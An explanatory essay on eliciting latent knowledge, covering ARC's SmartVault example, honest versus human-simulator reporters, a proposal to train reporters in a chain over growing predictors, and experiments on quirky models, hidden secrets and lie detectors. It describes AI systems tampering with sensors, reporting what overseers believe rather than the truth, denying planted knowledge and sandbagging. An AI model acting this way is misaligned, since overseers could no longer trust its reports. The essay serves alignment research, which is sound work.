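# Training honest reporters step by step on increasingly capable predictors

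## The problem: what a prediction model knows and what it tells us

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its questioners cannot observe. ("Latent" means hidden from the questioner.) The problem becomes pressing when people use an AI system's forecasts to choose between plans. A forecast can look good because the plan works, or because the plan interferes with the instruments that would have shown it failing.

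*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem under that name. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

### The SmartVault

Their running example is the SmartVault, a building that uses many sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works them instead. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. The system searches through many sequences, scores the predicted videos by how good they would look to a person, and runs the sequence with the best score.

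People can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too complicated. Among those, the search may find one that lets the diamond leave the building while the camera still shows a diamond on the pedestal. This is called sensor tampering. The search ranks only videos, so a convincing fake scores as well as a real video of a safe diamond. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because the owner would be adding equipment to protect the diamond from its own security system, and a clever enough plan might still defeat every sensor at once.

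The predictor, however, must have taken the tampering into account, because otherwise it could not have correctly forecast the camera's picture after the theft. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on informal signs, chiefly that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model predicts better because of it. The predictor's latent state is the set of internal values it computes while making its forecast. If the owner could get a truthful answer from that state to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", she could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the tampering worked.

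The reporter answers such questions. It takes the predictor's latent state and a question as input and outputs an answer. Training it requires examples labeled with known answers by the overseers, the people whose labels train and check the reporter. They can label easy cases, in which a weak AI works the actuators and anyone who studies the video and the actions can tell what happened. These cases may include tampering, but only clumsy tampering. The overseers cannot label complicated cases they do not understand, so the plan is to train the reporter on the easy ones and hope that it keeps answering correctly when the actions become too complicated to follow.

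### Two reporters with the same score

At least two very different reporters do equally well on the easy cases, which is a problem for that hope. It does seem reasonable at first, and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible.

To define two possible reporters exactly, ARC supposes that the predictor and the overseer each represent the world as a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached. The overseer's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have only a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A *direct translator* computes the overseer's variables from the predictor's. It looks through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the overseer's descriptions covers that spot. A *human simulator*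 ignores nearly all of the predictor's net. It works out what a person who had seen the actions and the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published in 2022 after a contest for solutions, compares two worlds that produce identical video. The table below adds a third case, an obvious theft. In each case, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

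| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Overseer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes (true) |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No (true) |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes (false) |

When an overseer labels a case correctly from the video and the actions, the human simulator reproduces the label because it states what the overseer believes. The direct translator gives the same answer because the label is also true, provided that the predictor has the facts right. Training penalises disagreement with the label, so neither reporter is penalised. Their answers differ only where the overseer's belief is false, as with the hacked camera, and there the overseer has no correct label to give. Worse, if a few such cases enter the training data with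 the wrong label, the human simulator copies the mistake and the direct translator is penalised for contradicting it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a proof of this argument. It models training as a system of cause and effect in which an evaluator rewards answers according to its own best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under that reward becomes a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, any training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may still produce the simulator. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The labels fit both "say whether the code is correct"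 and "say what the engineer would say", and the difference appears only when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows that such training can go wrong, but not how often it will. It does not apply to methods that prefer some capable agents to others, for instance by examining their internal workings, so these methods might avoid the problem. ARC had looked for its answer among such methods.

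### Arguing from the worst case

ARC tests training strategies through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally, and the builder says what the honest reporter would do in that world. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, ARC rejects the strategy.

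The breaker has to meet a standard too. The bad answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete, and there must be good reason to think the model understood the question and had the right answer available.

In several rounds of the game, the builder proposes better data. One person might operate the SmartVault, try to fool a second person, and then label the episode, since the operator knows what really happened. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It checks every trick a human operator might have thought of, so it matches the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack that exploits physics no human knows. The builder could then have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. But networks learn through gradient descent, a long series of small numerical corrections, and this may take much less computation than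 explaining the same knowledge in a way people can follow. The assistants could run out of computing power before the overseers caught up. After these rounds, the term "human simulator" also covers a reporter that gives the conclusions of the best-informed overseer possible with the available computing power, not just one that imitates an ordinary viewer.

The argument for such a severe test is that a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses human ability, with little warning and little time to find another. Arguments on paper are also quick to make. A serious drawback, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges, is that its approach may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A counterexample of this kind proves that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the strategy would fail on an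 actual neural network.

### Ontology mismatch

The difficulty behind all of ARC's counterexamples is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world, and a mismatch occurs when two ontologies do not correspond. For example, the best model for predicting video may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". This difficulty also affects another attempt at better data. If gradient descent finds better models of the world than human science does, people could perhaps adopt those models wholesale and use them to help label the data, but the models may lack the concepts that people want to label.

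In the simplest examples, which come from physics, people think in terms of solid objects and the predictor models atoms. Christiano and colleagues think the mismatch is unlikely to be this simple. A predictor might instead forecast social trends using abstractions that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a model whose workings a person would not recognise as concepts of any kind.

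The idea is easier to handle in a simple artificial world like John Conway's Game of Life, an unbounded grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears after four steps, shifted one square diagonally.

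Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who cannot see the grid and do not know the rules. They have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and they notice that the second often fires exactly 100 steps after the first. They suppose that something travels between the two and call it a glider. Then they train a model that predicts the readings well by filling a grid with live and dead cells and running the rules. Nothing in this model is labeled "glider", but the scientists' word corresponds to a certain arrangement of five cells in its grid. A direct translator has to contain that correspondence, while a human simulator does not need it.

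### What each reporter has to store

Since labels cannot separate the two reporters, ARC turned to regularizers, penalties added in training to favour some models over others that answer equally well. An obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity, roughly the amount of information needed to write the reporter down. This ought to favour the direct translator, which needs only instructions for finding each concept in the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, including all the connections between their concepts.

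The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which doesn't change, while the translator's entries may grow with no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues worked this out in a second, more detailed Game of Life example.

Here the overseers see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. The predictor works at the level of cells. It starts from a probability distribution over possible histories of the grid, discards every history that contradicts the counts so far, and uses the rest to predict the next counts. A different mode of prediction would be to forecast the counts by tracking whole gliders.

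The overseers don't know about cells. They think in terms of seven types of object, each with a size, a behaviour and an origin. Type D has size 5 and moves diagonally. If it is at (4, 10) at step 30, it will be at (5, 11) at step 34, just as a glider would. Type E has size 13 and moves in a straight line at speed 2. Type C switches between sizes 6 and 8. Two catch-all types, Active and Stable, cover whatever the overseers find confusing. The overseers still know some facts about these types, for instance that an Active region produces a D on 2% of steps.

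Every question has the form "What is the probability that a given place contains a given object at a given time?" The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for that object and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's remaining histories in which the pattern is at that place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to the counts an overseer would see, works out which histories of objects the overseer would infer from those counts, and adds up the probability the overseer would give to the object being there.

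Most of these operations take little information to specify, so the comparison depends mainly on one component on each side. The translator needs its dictionary of cell patterns, and a dictionary that lists every cell grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs rules for how objects behave, and these grow more slowly, because a rule such as "moves in a straight line at speed 2" is as short for a huge object as for a small one. If n is the number of cells in a typical pattern, the translator's complexity is roughly a + bn and the simulator's is c + g(n), where a, b and c are constants and g(n) grows more slowly than n.

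Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules of behaviour take 2,000 bits and each cell in the dictionary takes 2 bits. The five definite objects, A to E, have at most 33 cells between them, so the dictionary takes at most 66 bits and direct translation is much simpler. Now suppose that each object is a machine of 1,000 cells. The dictionary then takes 10,000 bits, while the rules of behaviour might need 2,300, so a penalty on complexity that used to select the honest reporter now selects the human simulator. Penalising computation time has the same problem, because the translator has to check every cell of a pattern and the simulator's work again grows more slowly.

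ARC says only that this reversal is "possible", and the example rests on assumptions that might not hold elsewhere. A "larger predictor" here is one that represents each familiar object with more cells, while its rules stay three lines long. The proportional growth also assumes that the dictionary cannot be shortened, but a large pattern built from repeating parts would take far less space than its cell count suggests. The human model in this world is a table with seven rows, and a real person's understanding of the world is far richer, which could put the crossing point very far off. However, a capable predictor probably already contains a good model of people, which a human simulator could reuse with almost no added complexity.

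The general claim assumes less than the example does, only that translation can become more complex than the human model. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists this condition among the features that make ELK hard. Where it holds, the same penalty encourages honesty with a small predictor and discourages it with a large one. Several entrants in ARC's contest therefore proposed training reporters in sequence, starting with a predictor for which direct translation is still the simplest way to answer, and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next.

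## Building the chain of predictors and reporters

The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the pair Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing a sequence of reporters. ARC summarized the idea their entries share without separating who contributed what. A proposal could win if it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so ARC needed a new counterexample to reject the idea but did not necessarily expect it to work.

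### The procedure

The proposal replaces one difficult translation with many smaller ones.

1. The developer trains a series of predictors, M_1 to M_N, each a little more complex than the one before. M_N is the predictor that the developer actually wants to use.
2. Using the overseers' labels, the developer fits a reporter, R_1, to M_1. The hope is that M_1 is simple enough for direct translation to be the simplest way to answer.
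3. The developer adapts R_1 to M_2. Training now looks for a reporter that gives the labeled answers from M_2's latent state and differs as little as possible from R_1.
4. The developer repeats the adaptation for each predictor up to M_N.

In the chain, the complexity penalty on R_(k+1) counts only what the developer has to add to or change in R_k, whereas an ordinary complexity penalty on R_N would count everything R_N contains.

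Christiano and colleagues wrote pseudocode for training a single reporter, which shows what one link in the chain might look like. Their predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that summarises a situation as a list of numbers, z, and produces video from that list. It estimates z twice, once from only the earlier footage and the planned actions, and once with the footage of what happened next as well. Training rewards accurate video and penalises any gap between the two estimates. The reporter is trained on the second estimate, so that the labels and z concern the same events. It can then be applied to the z that the predictor computes before anyone acts.

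The reporter's training minimises its error on the labeled questions plus a penalty, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of its weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). ARC's summary of the chain does not specify how to measure the difference between two reporters, but this penalty is easy to adapt. If θ_k stands for the list of weights in R_k, the quantity to minimise at each link becomes

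error of R_(k+1) on the labeled questions + 0.1 × ‖θ_(k+1) − θ_k‖²

where the last term is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Setting θ_0 to zero gives back the original penalty for R_1. A cruder method would be to start training R_(k+1) from the weights of R_k and stop early, before they have moved far.

The labeled cases are recordings of past events, so the developer can reuse them at every link of the chain. Only the latent state changes, because each new predictor processes the recordings differently.

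### Why honesty might carry over

The argument for the chain has the form of a mathematical induction, in which a statement holds for the first case and passes from each case to the next. It has two premises:

- R_1 is a direct translator.
- At every link, turning a direct translator for M_k into a direct translator for M_(k+1) adds less complexity than turning it into a human simulator.

Write T_k for the direct translator for M_k, S_k for the human simulator, and C(B | A) for the information needed to specify B to someone who already has A. The update cost of staying honest is then C(T_(k+1) | T_k), and the premise about updates requires that

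C(T_(k+1) | T_k) < C(S_(k+1) | T_k) for every k from 1 to N − 1.

Suppose that training always finds the reporter that is easiest to learn among those that fit the labels. R_2 is then a direct translator because R_1 was one, R_3 is one because R_2 was, and so on up to R_N. The start is the only point where the argument requires direct translation to be simpler overall than human simulation.

The Alignment Research Center gave an informal reason to expect that updating a direct translator will add little complexity. Switching from a direct translator to a human simulator always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity, because a translator contains no model of how people reach their beliefs. The complexity added by updating the translator depends on how much the predictor has changed, so if the developer places the predictors close enough together, the update should eventually add less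 complexity than the switch.

Smaller steps would help a great deal under the squared-weight penalty. If halving the gap between two predictors halves the distance each weight has to move, the penalty on the honest update falls to a quarter, while the penalty on a switch stays roughly the same. But ARC offered this as an intuition, not a proof. In ARC's own counterexample, a predictor starts to use a new mode of prediction, so a small change in the predictor may need a large change in the translator.

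The induction also depends on penalising complexity rather than computation time. ARC noted that for a simple predictor, direct translation may be either the simplest or the fastest way to answer, so a penalty on time might help select R_1. It would not prevent later reporters from switching to simulation. A developer can copy most of R_k into R_(k+1), but R_(k+1) still has to run in full for every question. Once a simulator would run faster than a translator, a penalty on time favours the simulator, however similar the last two predictors were.

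### A worked example

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that a human simulator takes 1,000 bits to specify for any predictor, and that a direct translator for M_k takes 200 × k bits. Suppose also that each translator contains all of the previous one, and that a simulator can't reuse any of the previous translator.

| Predictor | Translator from scratch | Simulator from scratch | Selected from scratch | Honest update in the chain | Switch in the chain | Selected in the chain |
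|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | Translator | – | – | Translator |
| M_4 | 800 bits | 1,000 bits | Translator | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | Translator |
| M_5 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Tie | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | Translator |
| M_6 | 1,200 bits | 1,000 bits | Simulator | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | Translator |
| M_10 | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Simulator | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | Translator |

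If the developer trains a new reporter from scratch for each predictor, training produces a simulator from M_6 onwards. In the chain, training still produces the honest reporter up to M_10, where it is twice as complex as a simulator. The penalty still favours the honest reporter because R_9 already contains 1,800 of its 2,000 bits.

The chain does not need every predictor in the series. A jump of four places adds 800 bits to the translator, which is still less than 1,000, so M_1, M_5, M_9 and M_10 would be enough. A jump straight from M_1 to M_10 would add 1,800 bits, so training would select the simulator. A single gap that is too wide is enough to break the chain, and later steps are unlikely to repair it. Once R_k is a simulator, the reporter that needs the fewest extra bits for the next predictor is almost certainly another simulator, because it only has to find the predicted video,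 which every predictor outputs in the same format. Returning to honesty would require the bits for a complete translator. A chain therefore preserves dishonesty at least as well as honesty, and the labels may not reveal the switch to a simulator.

The chain also tolerates more mistakes in the labels. A human simulator reproduces an overseer's mistake without needing extra bits, while an honest reporter has to store it as an exception. Christiano and colleagues expected that any training method that favours honesty when the labels are perfect would also tolerate a small number of errors. In the example, if each exception takes 20 bits, an honest reporter trained from scratch on M_4 has an advantage of only 200 bits, which ten wrong labels would cancel. At the link from M_3 to M_4, the advantage is 800 bits, so the honest reporter would still be ahead after 39 new mistakes.

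The 1,000 bits for switching is the figure most open to doubt. It assumes that the simulator needs its own model of people and can't reuse the predictor's. If 50 bits were enough to locate the predictor's model and read off its conclusions, training would favor switching over a 200-bit honest update at the first link where this was possible. The developer would then need steps more than four times as fine, and the fixed number of bits for switching, on which the whole argument depends, would be small. The danger probably grows along the chain, because stronger predictors may know much more about people.

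Christiano and colleagues thought such reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together, and they warned against letting a reporter share weights with the predictor to speed up the reporter's training. They concentrated on simulators that model people independently, reasoning that training could still produce one even if a method prevented the reuse. For a chain, however, the simulator that borrows the predictor's model is more dangerous, because it makes switching easy.

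Another of their suggestions, training separate reporters for different kinds of question or even for a single fixed question, could widen the margin again. An honest reporter that only reports where diamonds are needs to translate only a few concepts, whereas a simulator that includes its own model of people needs the whole model to answer even one question well. If the 200-bit update in the example divides evenly among ten kinds of question, each honest reporter needs 20 bits per link and each simulator still needs 1,000. The developer could then take much larger steps. Splitting would also help against a simulator that needs only 50 bits because it can find everything else in the predictor, but the honest update would be only 30 bits smaller, instead of 980.

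### What to make the chain from

ARC's summary asks only for "gradually more complex predictors", which leaves the developer to decide what should change from one to the next.

The chain could be a family of models of increasing size, each trained separately. It would start with a small model, which makes it easier to believe that direct translation is the simplest way to read that model. Moving from one model to the next is difficult because nothing in training forces separately trained networks to keep the same concept in the same place. Swapping two neurons inside a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. For two layers of 1,000 neurons, stating which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other can take about 8,500 bits, even if the two networks have learned the same things. A direct translator might need to match only some of those neurons,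 but the human simulator needs almost none of this information because it can work from the predicted video.

The larger model's latent state will usually be longer as well, so the old reporter cannot read it without an added layer. The developer could reduce both problems by initializing each larger model as a copy of the smaller one with extra neurons, so that the old concepts at least start in the same places.

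Checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different moments in its training, avoid the matching problem because the latent state keeps its length and each neuron is the same neuron at the next checkpoint, with slightly different weights. After training, the developer can also choose which checkpoints to use, taking more from periods when the network was changing quickly.

It is less clear that a chain of checkpoints has a good starting point. An early checkpoint of a huge network has as many neurons as the final version, so it is a simple predictor only in that it has learned little. If it has learned too little, it does not track the diamond, and an honest reporter has nothing to translate. M_1 has to come late enough for the network to represent the relevant facts, but early enough for direct translation to still be the simplest way of reporting them. The network may learn different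 facts at different times, and it may learn some only after human simulation has become simpler than direct translation.

A third way to build the sequence is to vary the plans that the predictor learns from. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues noted that a predictor trained only on a weak AI's actions may forecast sophisticated plans badly, so the developer might have to train it in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans. They did not propose this as a way to train reporters, but a developer could use the rounds as a chain, starting with a predictor that understands only plans people can follow and fitting a new reporter after each round.

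As with checkpoints, each round can continue training the same network, so concepts need not move to different parts of it. The rounds also make the predictor better at handling complicated plans, which matters because the original problem arises when plans become too complicated for overseers to judge. But the predictor can learn what a new kind of plan does only if someone carries such plans out. In each round, the SmartVault would run plans more sophisticated than any its current reporter had dealt with. Some of these plans might tamper with the camera, so it would be safer for the owner to practise with something less valuable than the diamond.

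These choices can be combined, for example by saving several checkpoints within each round of plans. In the inductive argument, a chain of checkpoints makes it more plausible that updates will take little compute, and a family of model sizes makes it easier to believe that the first reporter is honest.

### The price of small steps

Small steps are good for honesty but may be expensive, because a family of separate models requires the developer to train every member. Suppose that each predictor costs r times as much to train as the one before it. Measured against the cost of the final model, the earlier ones cost

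1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + …

which comes to at most 1/(r − 1). If each predictor costs ten times as much as the last, the earlier models add about 11%. If each costs twice as much, they add almost 100%, so the chain costs nearly double the final model. The table applies the same arithmetic to a chain whose first predictor costs about a thousandth as much as its last.

| Cost of each predictor relative to the one before | Links needed | Extra training cost |
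|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 11% |
| 2 times | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 1.25 times | 31 | about 400% |
| 1.1 times | 73 | about 1,000% |

These figures exclude the reporters and are based on training every model from scratch. Growing each model from the previous one would lower the figures somewhat.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the same predictor without any precautions. An extra 11% probably meets that standard. Doubling the computation is harder to defend, and multiplying it by eleven is plainly too much. But the family that adds only 11% has tenfold jumps between predictors, which is where the claim that neighbouring predictors are similar is weakest. The developer of a family of sizes therefore has to choose between a chain that takes little extra computation and one in which the inductive argument is believable.

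Checkpoints remove most of this conflict. A training run produces all the intermediate versions of the network anyway, so saving them takes little more than storage. The developer must still run each saved predictor on the labeled cases and adapt the reporter. If one adaptation took a thousandth of the computation needed to train the final predictor, a chain of 100 checkpoints would add 10% to that computation, about as much as a family of sizes with tenfold jumps and only three links. Rounds of increasingly sophisticated plans also add little computation if the developer needs them anyway to train a good predictor.

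### Control over training

The method assumes control over how the predictor is trained. Someone who has only the finished M_N cannot build the chain, because they cannot tell from the final weights what the earlier versions were like.

This is a weak objection for a company that trains its own models. Christiano and colleagues define ELK as starting with a network design, a measure of error and a training algorithm, and they allow a solution to change both the design and the training procedure. The new procedure has to use a similar amount of computation, and the resulting model has to run in similar time and do about as well at its original task.

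A chain of checkpoints fits these terms well. The final predictor is the same one the developer would have trained without a chain, so it predicts just as accurately. Once R_N exists, the earlier predictors and reporters are no longer needed, and the finished system runs only M_N and R_N. If the developer instead grows each model from a smaller one, M_N is produced differently, and the developer would have to check that it still predicts as well as a model trained in the usual way.

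The objection still applies to everyone else. An outside auditor, or a company that has downloaded another company's model, would need the original developer to have saved intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints) and to be willing to share them. If nobody saved any, the only way to get a chain is to train the model again. A developer who might use the method later therefore has to save checkpoints from the start, before knowing which ones the chain will need.

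### Honest early, honest later

The Alignment Research Center connected the sequence of reporters with an optimistic view that it called common among machine learning researchers, though it did not name any who held it. On this view, developers can train a system to be honest early in training, and it will stay honest as it becomes more capable because preserving honesty takes only small updates, while switching to dishonesty would take a bigger one.

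The reasoning closely resembles the inductive argument, but it usually concerns a single system that learns to predict and to answer questions in the same training run. Nobody saves a series of predictors or penalizes the difference between one reporter and the next. Gradient descent is supposed to provide the same protection, because each update changes the network only slightly.

That is weaker protection than an explicit penalty. Gradient descent makes a very large number of small corrections, which together can change a network completely. Even a large change, such as a switch to dishonesty, could therefore happen gradually if no step increased the training error. For example, a network might combine an honest answer with a simulated one and slowly give the simulated answer more weight. When the overseers' labels contain mistakes that a simulator can copy, training would push the network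 in that direction.

If training found the simplest reporter at each link of the chain, it would not build a simulator piece by piece, because a partial simulator adds complexity without helping to answer any questions. In practice, though, a developer would have to search for each R_(k+1) by gradient descent too, and might not find the simplest one. The chain's protection against a simulator built this way therefore depends on how well the search works.

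Training everything together might make it easier for the reporter to stay honest. If the system has to keep answering questions throughout its training, the corrections can adjust the predictor as well as the reporter, which might lead the predictor to keep storing facts where the reporter can find them. However, joint training also makes it easier for the reporter to use the predictor's model of people, and so to become a simulator. It is unclear from this reasoning alone which effect would be larger, and experiments on real networks are needed to find out whether trained honesty lasts.

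Both the chain and the optimistic view also take an honest beginning for granted, which correct answers on easy cases do not guarantee.

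## Getting an honest first reporter and testing it

The developer needs a reason to believe that R_1, the first reporter in the chain, is a direct translator. There is a theoretical reason, but a test would be more convincing. Whether a test is possible depends on how the first predictor's knowledge compares with that of the people who check it.

### Choosing the first predictor

A direct translator and a human simulator behave alike if M_1 represents nothing the overseer doesn't know. M_1 then misses any theft the overseer misses, so an honest report of what M_1 represents repeats the overseer's mistake. If M_1 represents far more than anyone knows, the two reporters often disagree, but nobody can tell which is right.

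The solution is to use two overseers with different information. The less informed overseer labels the training data, and the better informed one only grades the reporter's answers after training. M_1 should have more information than the first overseer but no more than the second. In the SmartVault, the first overseer might have the footage and the list of actions, while the second is standing in the room or planned the theft herself. The second overseer could even be the same person a week later, after the fake screen in front of the camera has torn.

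The table shows what each reporter would answer when asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

| What happens | Training overseer believes | M_1 has worked out | Held-out overseer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief plays old footage to the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| A camera fault shows an empty pedestal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
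| A thief uses a trick that M_1 has not learned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief uses a trick that only M_1 understands | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the old footage and the camera fault give a usable test. Both are needed, because a reporter that reported theft whenever anything looked unusual would get the old footage right and the camera fault wrong. On the trick that M_1 has not learned, an honest reporter fails along with the simulator, so a poor score may reflect a gap in what M_1 has learned rather than dishonesty in the reporter. To check, the developer can train a spare reporter directly on the held-out overseer's labels. If that reporter can't find the answer in M_1's latent state either, the answer probably isn't there. The trick that only M_1 has learned is unusable because the held-out overseer marks the honest answer wrong.

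The developer can create the gap between M_1 and the first overseer by making M_1 more knowledgeable or by telling the overseer less. Telling the overseer less keeps M_1 simple, which helps direct translation, but the developer can withhold too much. If the overseer sees only the last frame of the video, a simulator needs only the rule "answer yes if the picture shows a diamond", which is shorter than almost any translation. It is probably better to withhold a piece of evidence and let the overseer reason fully about the rest.

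### What simplicity adds to correct labels

Both reporters fit correct labels, so an honest R_1 also depends on M_1 being simple enough for a complexity penalty to favour direct translation. This sets an upper limit on M_1, and the need for a test sets a lower one. No theory gives the range between these limits for a real network, and for some questions there may be no M_1 that meets both.

Simplicity also only decides between reporters that fit the labels about equally well, so the developer has to keep labelling mistakes rare. Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to do this. Training can penalise an answer only when an overseer finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so an unsure overseer does no harm. An AI critic can point out how the overseer might be wrong, which should reduce confident errors. The developer can also look for labels that have an unusually large effect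 on the reporter's answers where a translator and a simulator would differ, and recheck or discard them. The held-out cases would be useful for finding these labels, but a case used to choose training data can no longer serve as an independent test.

### The proposal to test whether honesty generalizes

Paul Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* in 2021, some months before the ELK report. In his example, a language model has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its trainers can use textbooks and dictionaries to check answers about French grammar and the literal meaning of words, but they can't judge a sentence's tone. They train the model to answer well on grammar and meaning. The experimenters then ask bilingual speakers, whose judgments of tone weren't used in training, to assess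 the model's answers about tone.

The model must already use tone to predict the next word, so a failure would suggest that it doesn't report what it knows. Since tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano preferred to compare two models on the same subject, one trained on that subject and one not. The experimenters could also hold out a language, or train on sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and test at college level. Christiano wanted only three to five categories because the real problem involves few jumps: from questions people answer quickly to ones that take careful thought, then to ones that need very thorough analysis, and finally to ones nobody ever gets right.

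Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not carry over to a third. He thought success was more likely if people also penalised implausible answers about tone, which they can recognise without knowing the right answer. A model trained this way has to either tell the truth about tone or make up convincing answers, and since it has to tell the truth elsewhere, honesty might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

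His main worry was that the test might be too easy. The internet contains many honest explanations of French and few skilful fabrications about it, so a model might succeed by imitating the honest explanations. It couldn't do this for facts no human has written about. A better analogy would be a model that plays a strategy game and then learns to explain positions without having read any commentary.

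### Trusted cases and quirky models

In two 2023 experiments, researchers trained on cases where people could trust the answer and tested on cases where they could not. Fabien Roger and colleagues worked on measurement tampering, which is very close to the SmartVault problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes how Roger's group trained models to predict various measurements that stand in for an outcome. The group then trained detectors of the outcome using only examples in which the measurements were accurate, and tested whether the detectors still tracked the outcome when the measurements were misleading. A detector that had only learned to repeat the measurements would do perfectly in training and fail this test.

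Mallen and colleagues objected that nothing in this design teaches the model the true outcome, so a detector may fail because the model doesn't know it. They built "quirky" models to remove that doubt. Each learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 quirky models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

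The reporter here is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the values in one layer of the network and reads the result as "true" or "false". The group trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. To compare tasks, they worked out how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

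share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, these averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best kind of probe, which compares the network's state after "true" and after "false", recovered 75% of the gap on average, for an AUROC of about 0.79. The share recovered varied widely, from 88% on multiplication to 40% on a set of science questions. When the probe didn't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, it recovered 89%.

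The models seemed to represent the correct answers even in Bob's contexts. Probes trained on the truth there scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's contexts, so most of the drop in score came from how the probes generalized. Probes on middle layers kept tracking the truth in Bob's contexts, but those on late layers became less predictable, perhaps because the network was already computing the wrong answer by then.

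This is good evidence that a very simple reporter can stay truthful where a model's output does not. A linear probe is too simple to contain its own model of human belief, so its success is also consistent with the idea that simplicity helps honesty. But the probe outperformed a reporter that gives the answer the model is about to output, which is different from a human simulator. The researchers also added Bob's mistakes late, through small changes to a network that already represented the truth, which may have left the truth unusually easy to find.

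### Tests on secrets and lies

Later experiments have been less encouraging about training a detector on known cases, though other ways of getting the information out are sometimes easy. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One behaved as if it knew the user was female but denied this when asked. An auditor who hadn't been told the secret then tried to discover it, and the experimenters could check the guess because they had planted the secret. In the most effective techniques, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret. The auditor didn't need to read the model's internal state. This works on a model with a shallow habit of denial, but a human simulator has no separate true answer to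 reveal.

The clearest negative result comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026). They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In many of the settings, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the first one. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" using half of the types of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more types didn't help, and any transfer depended on surface resemblance between the lies. For example, training on one false claim of inability helped to detect deliberately weak chess play, while detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught such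 underperformance.

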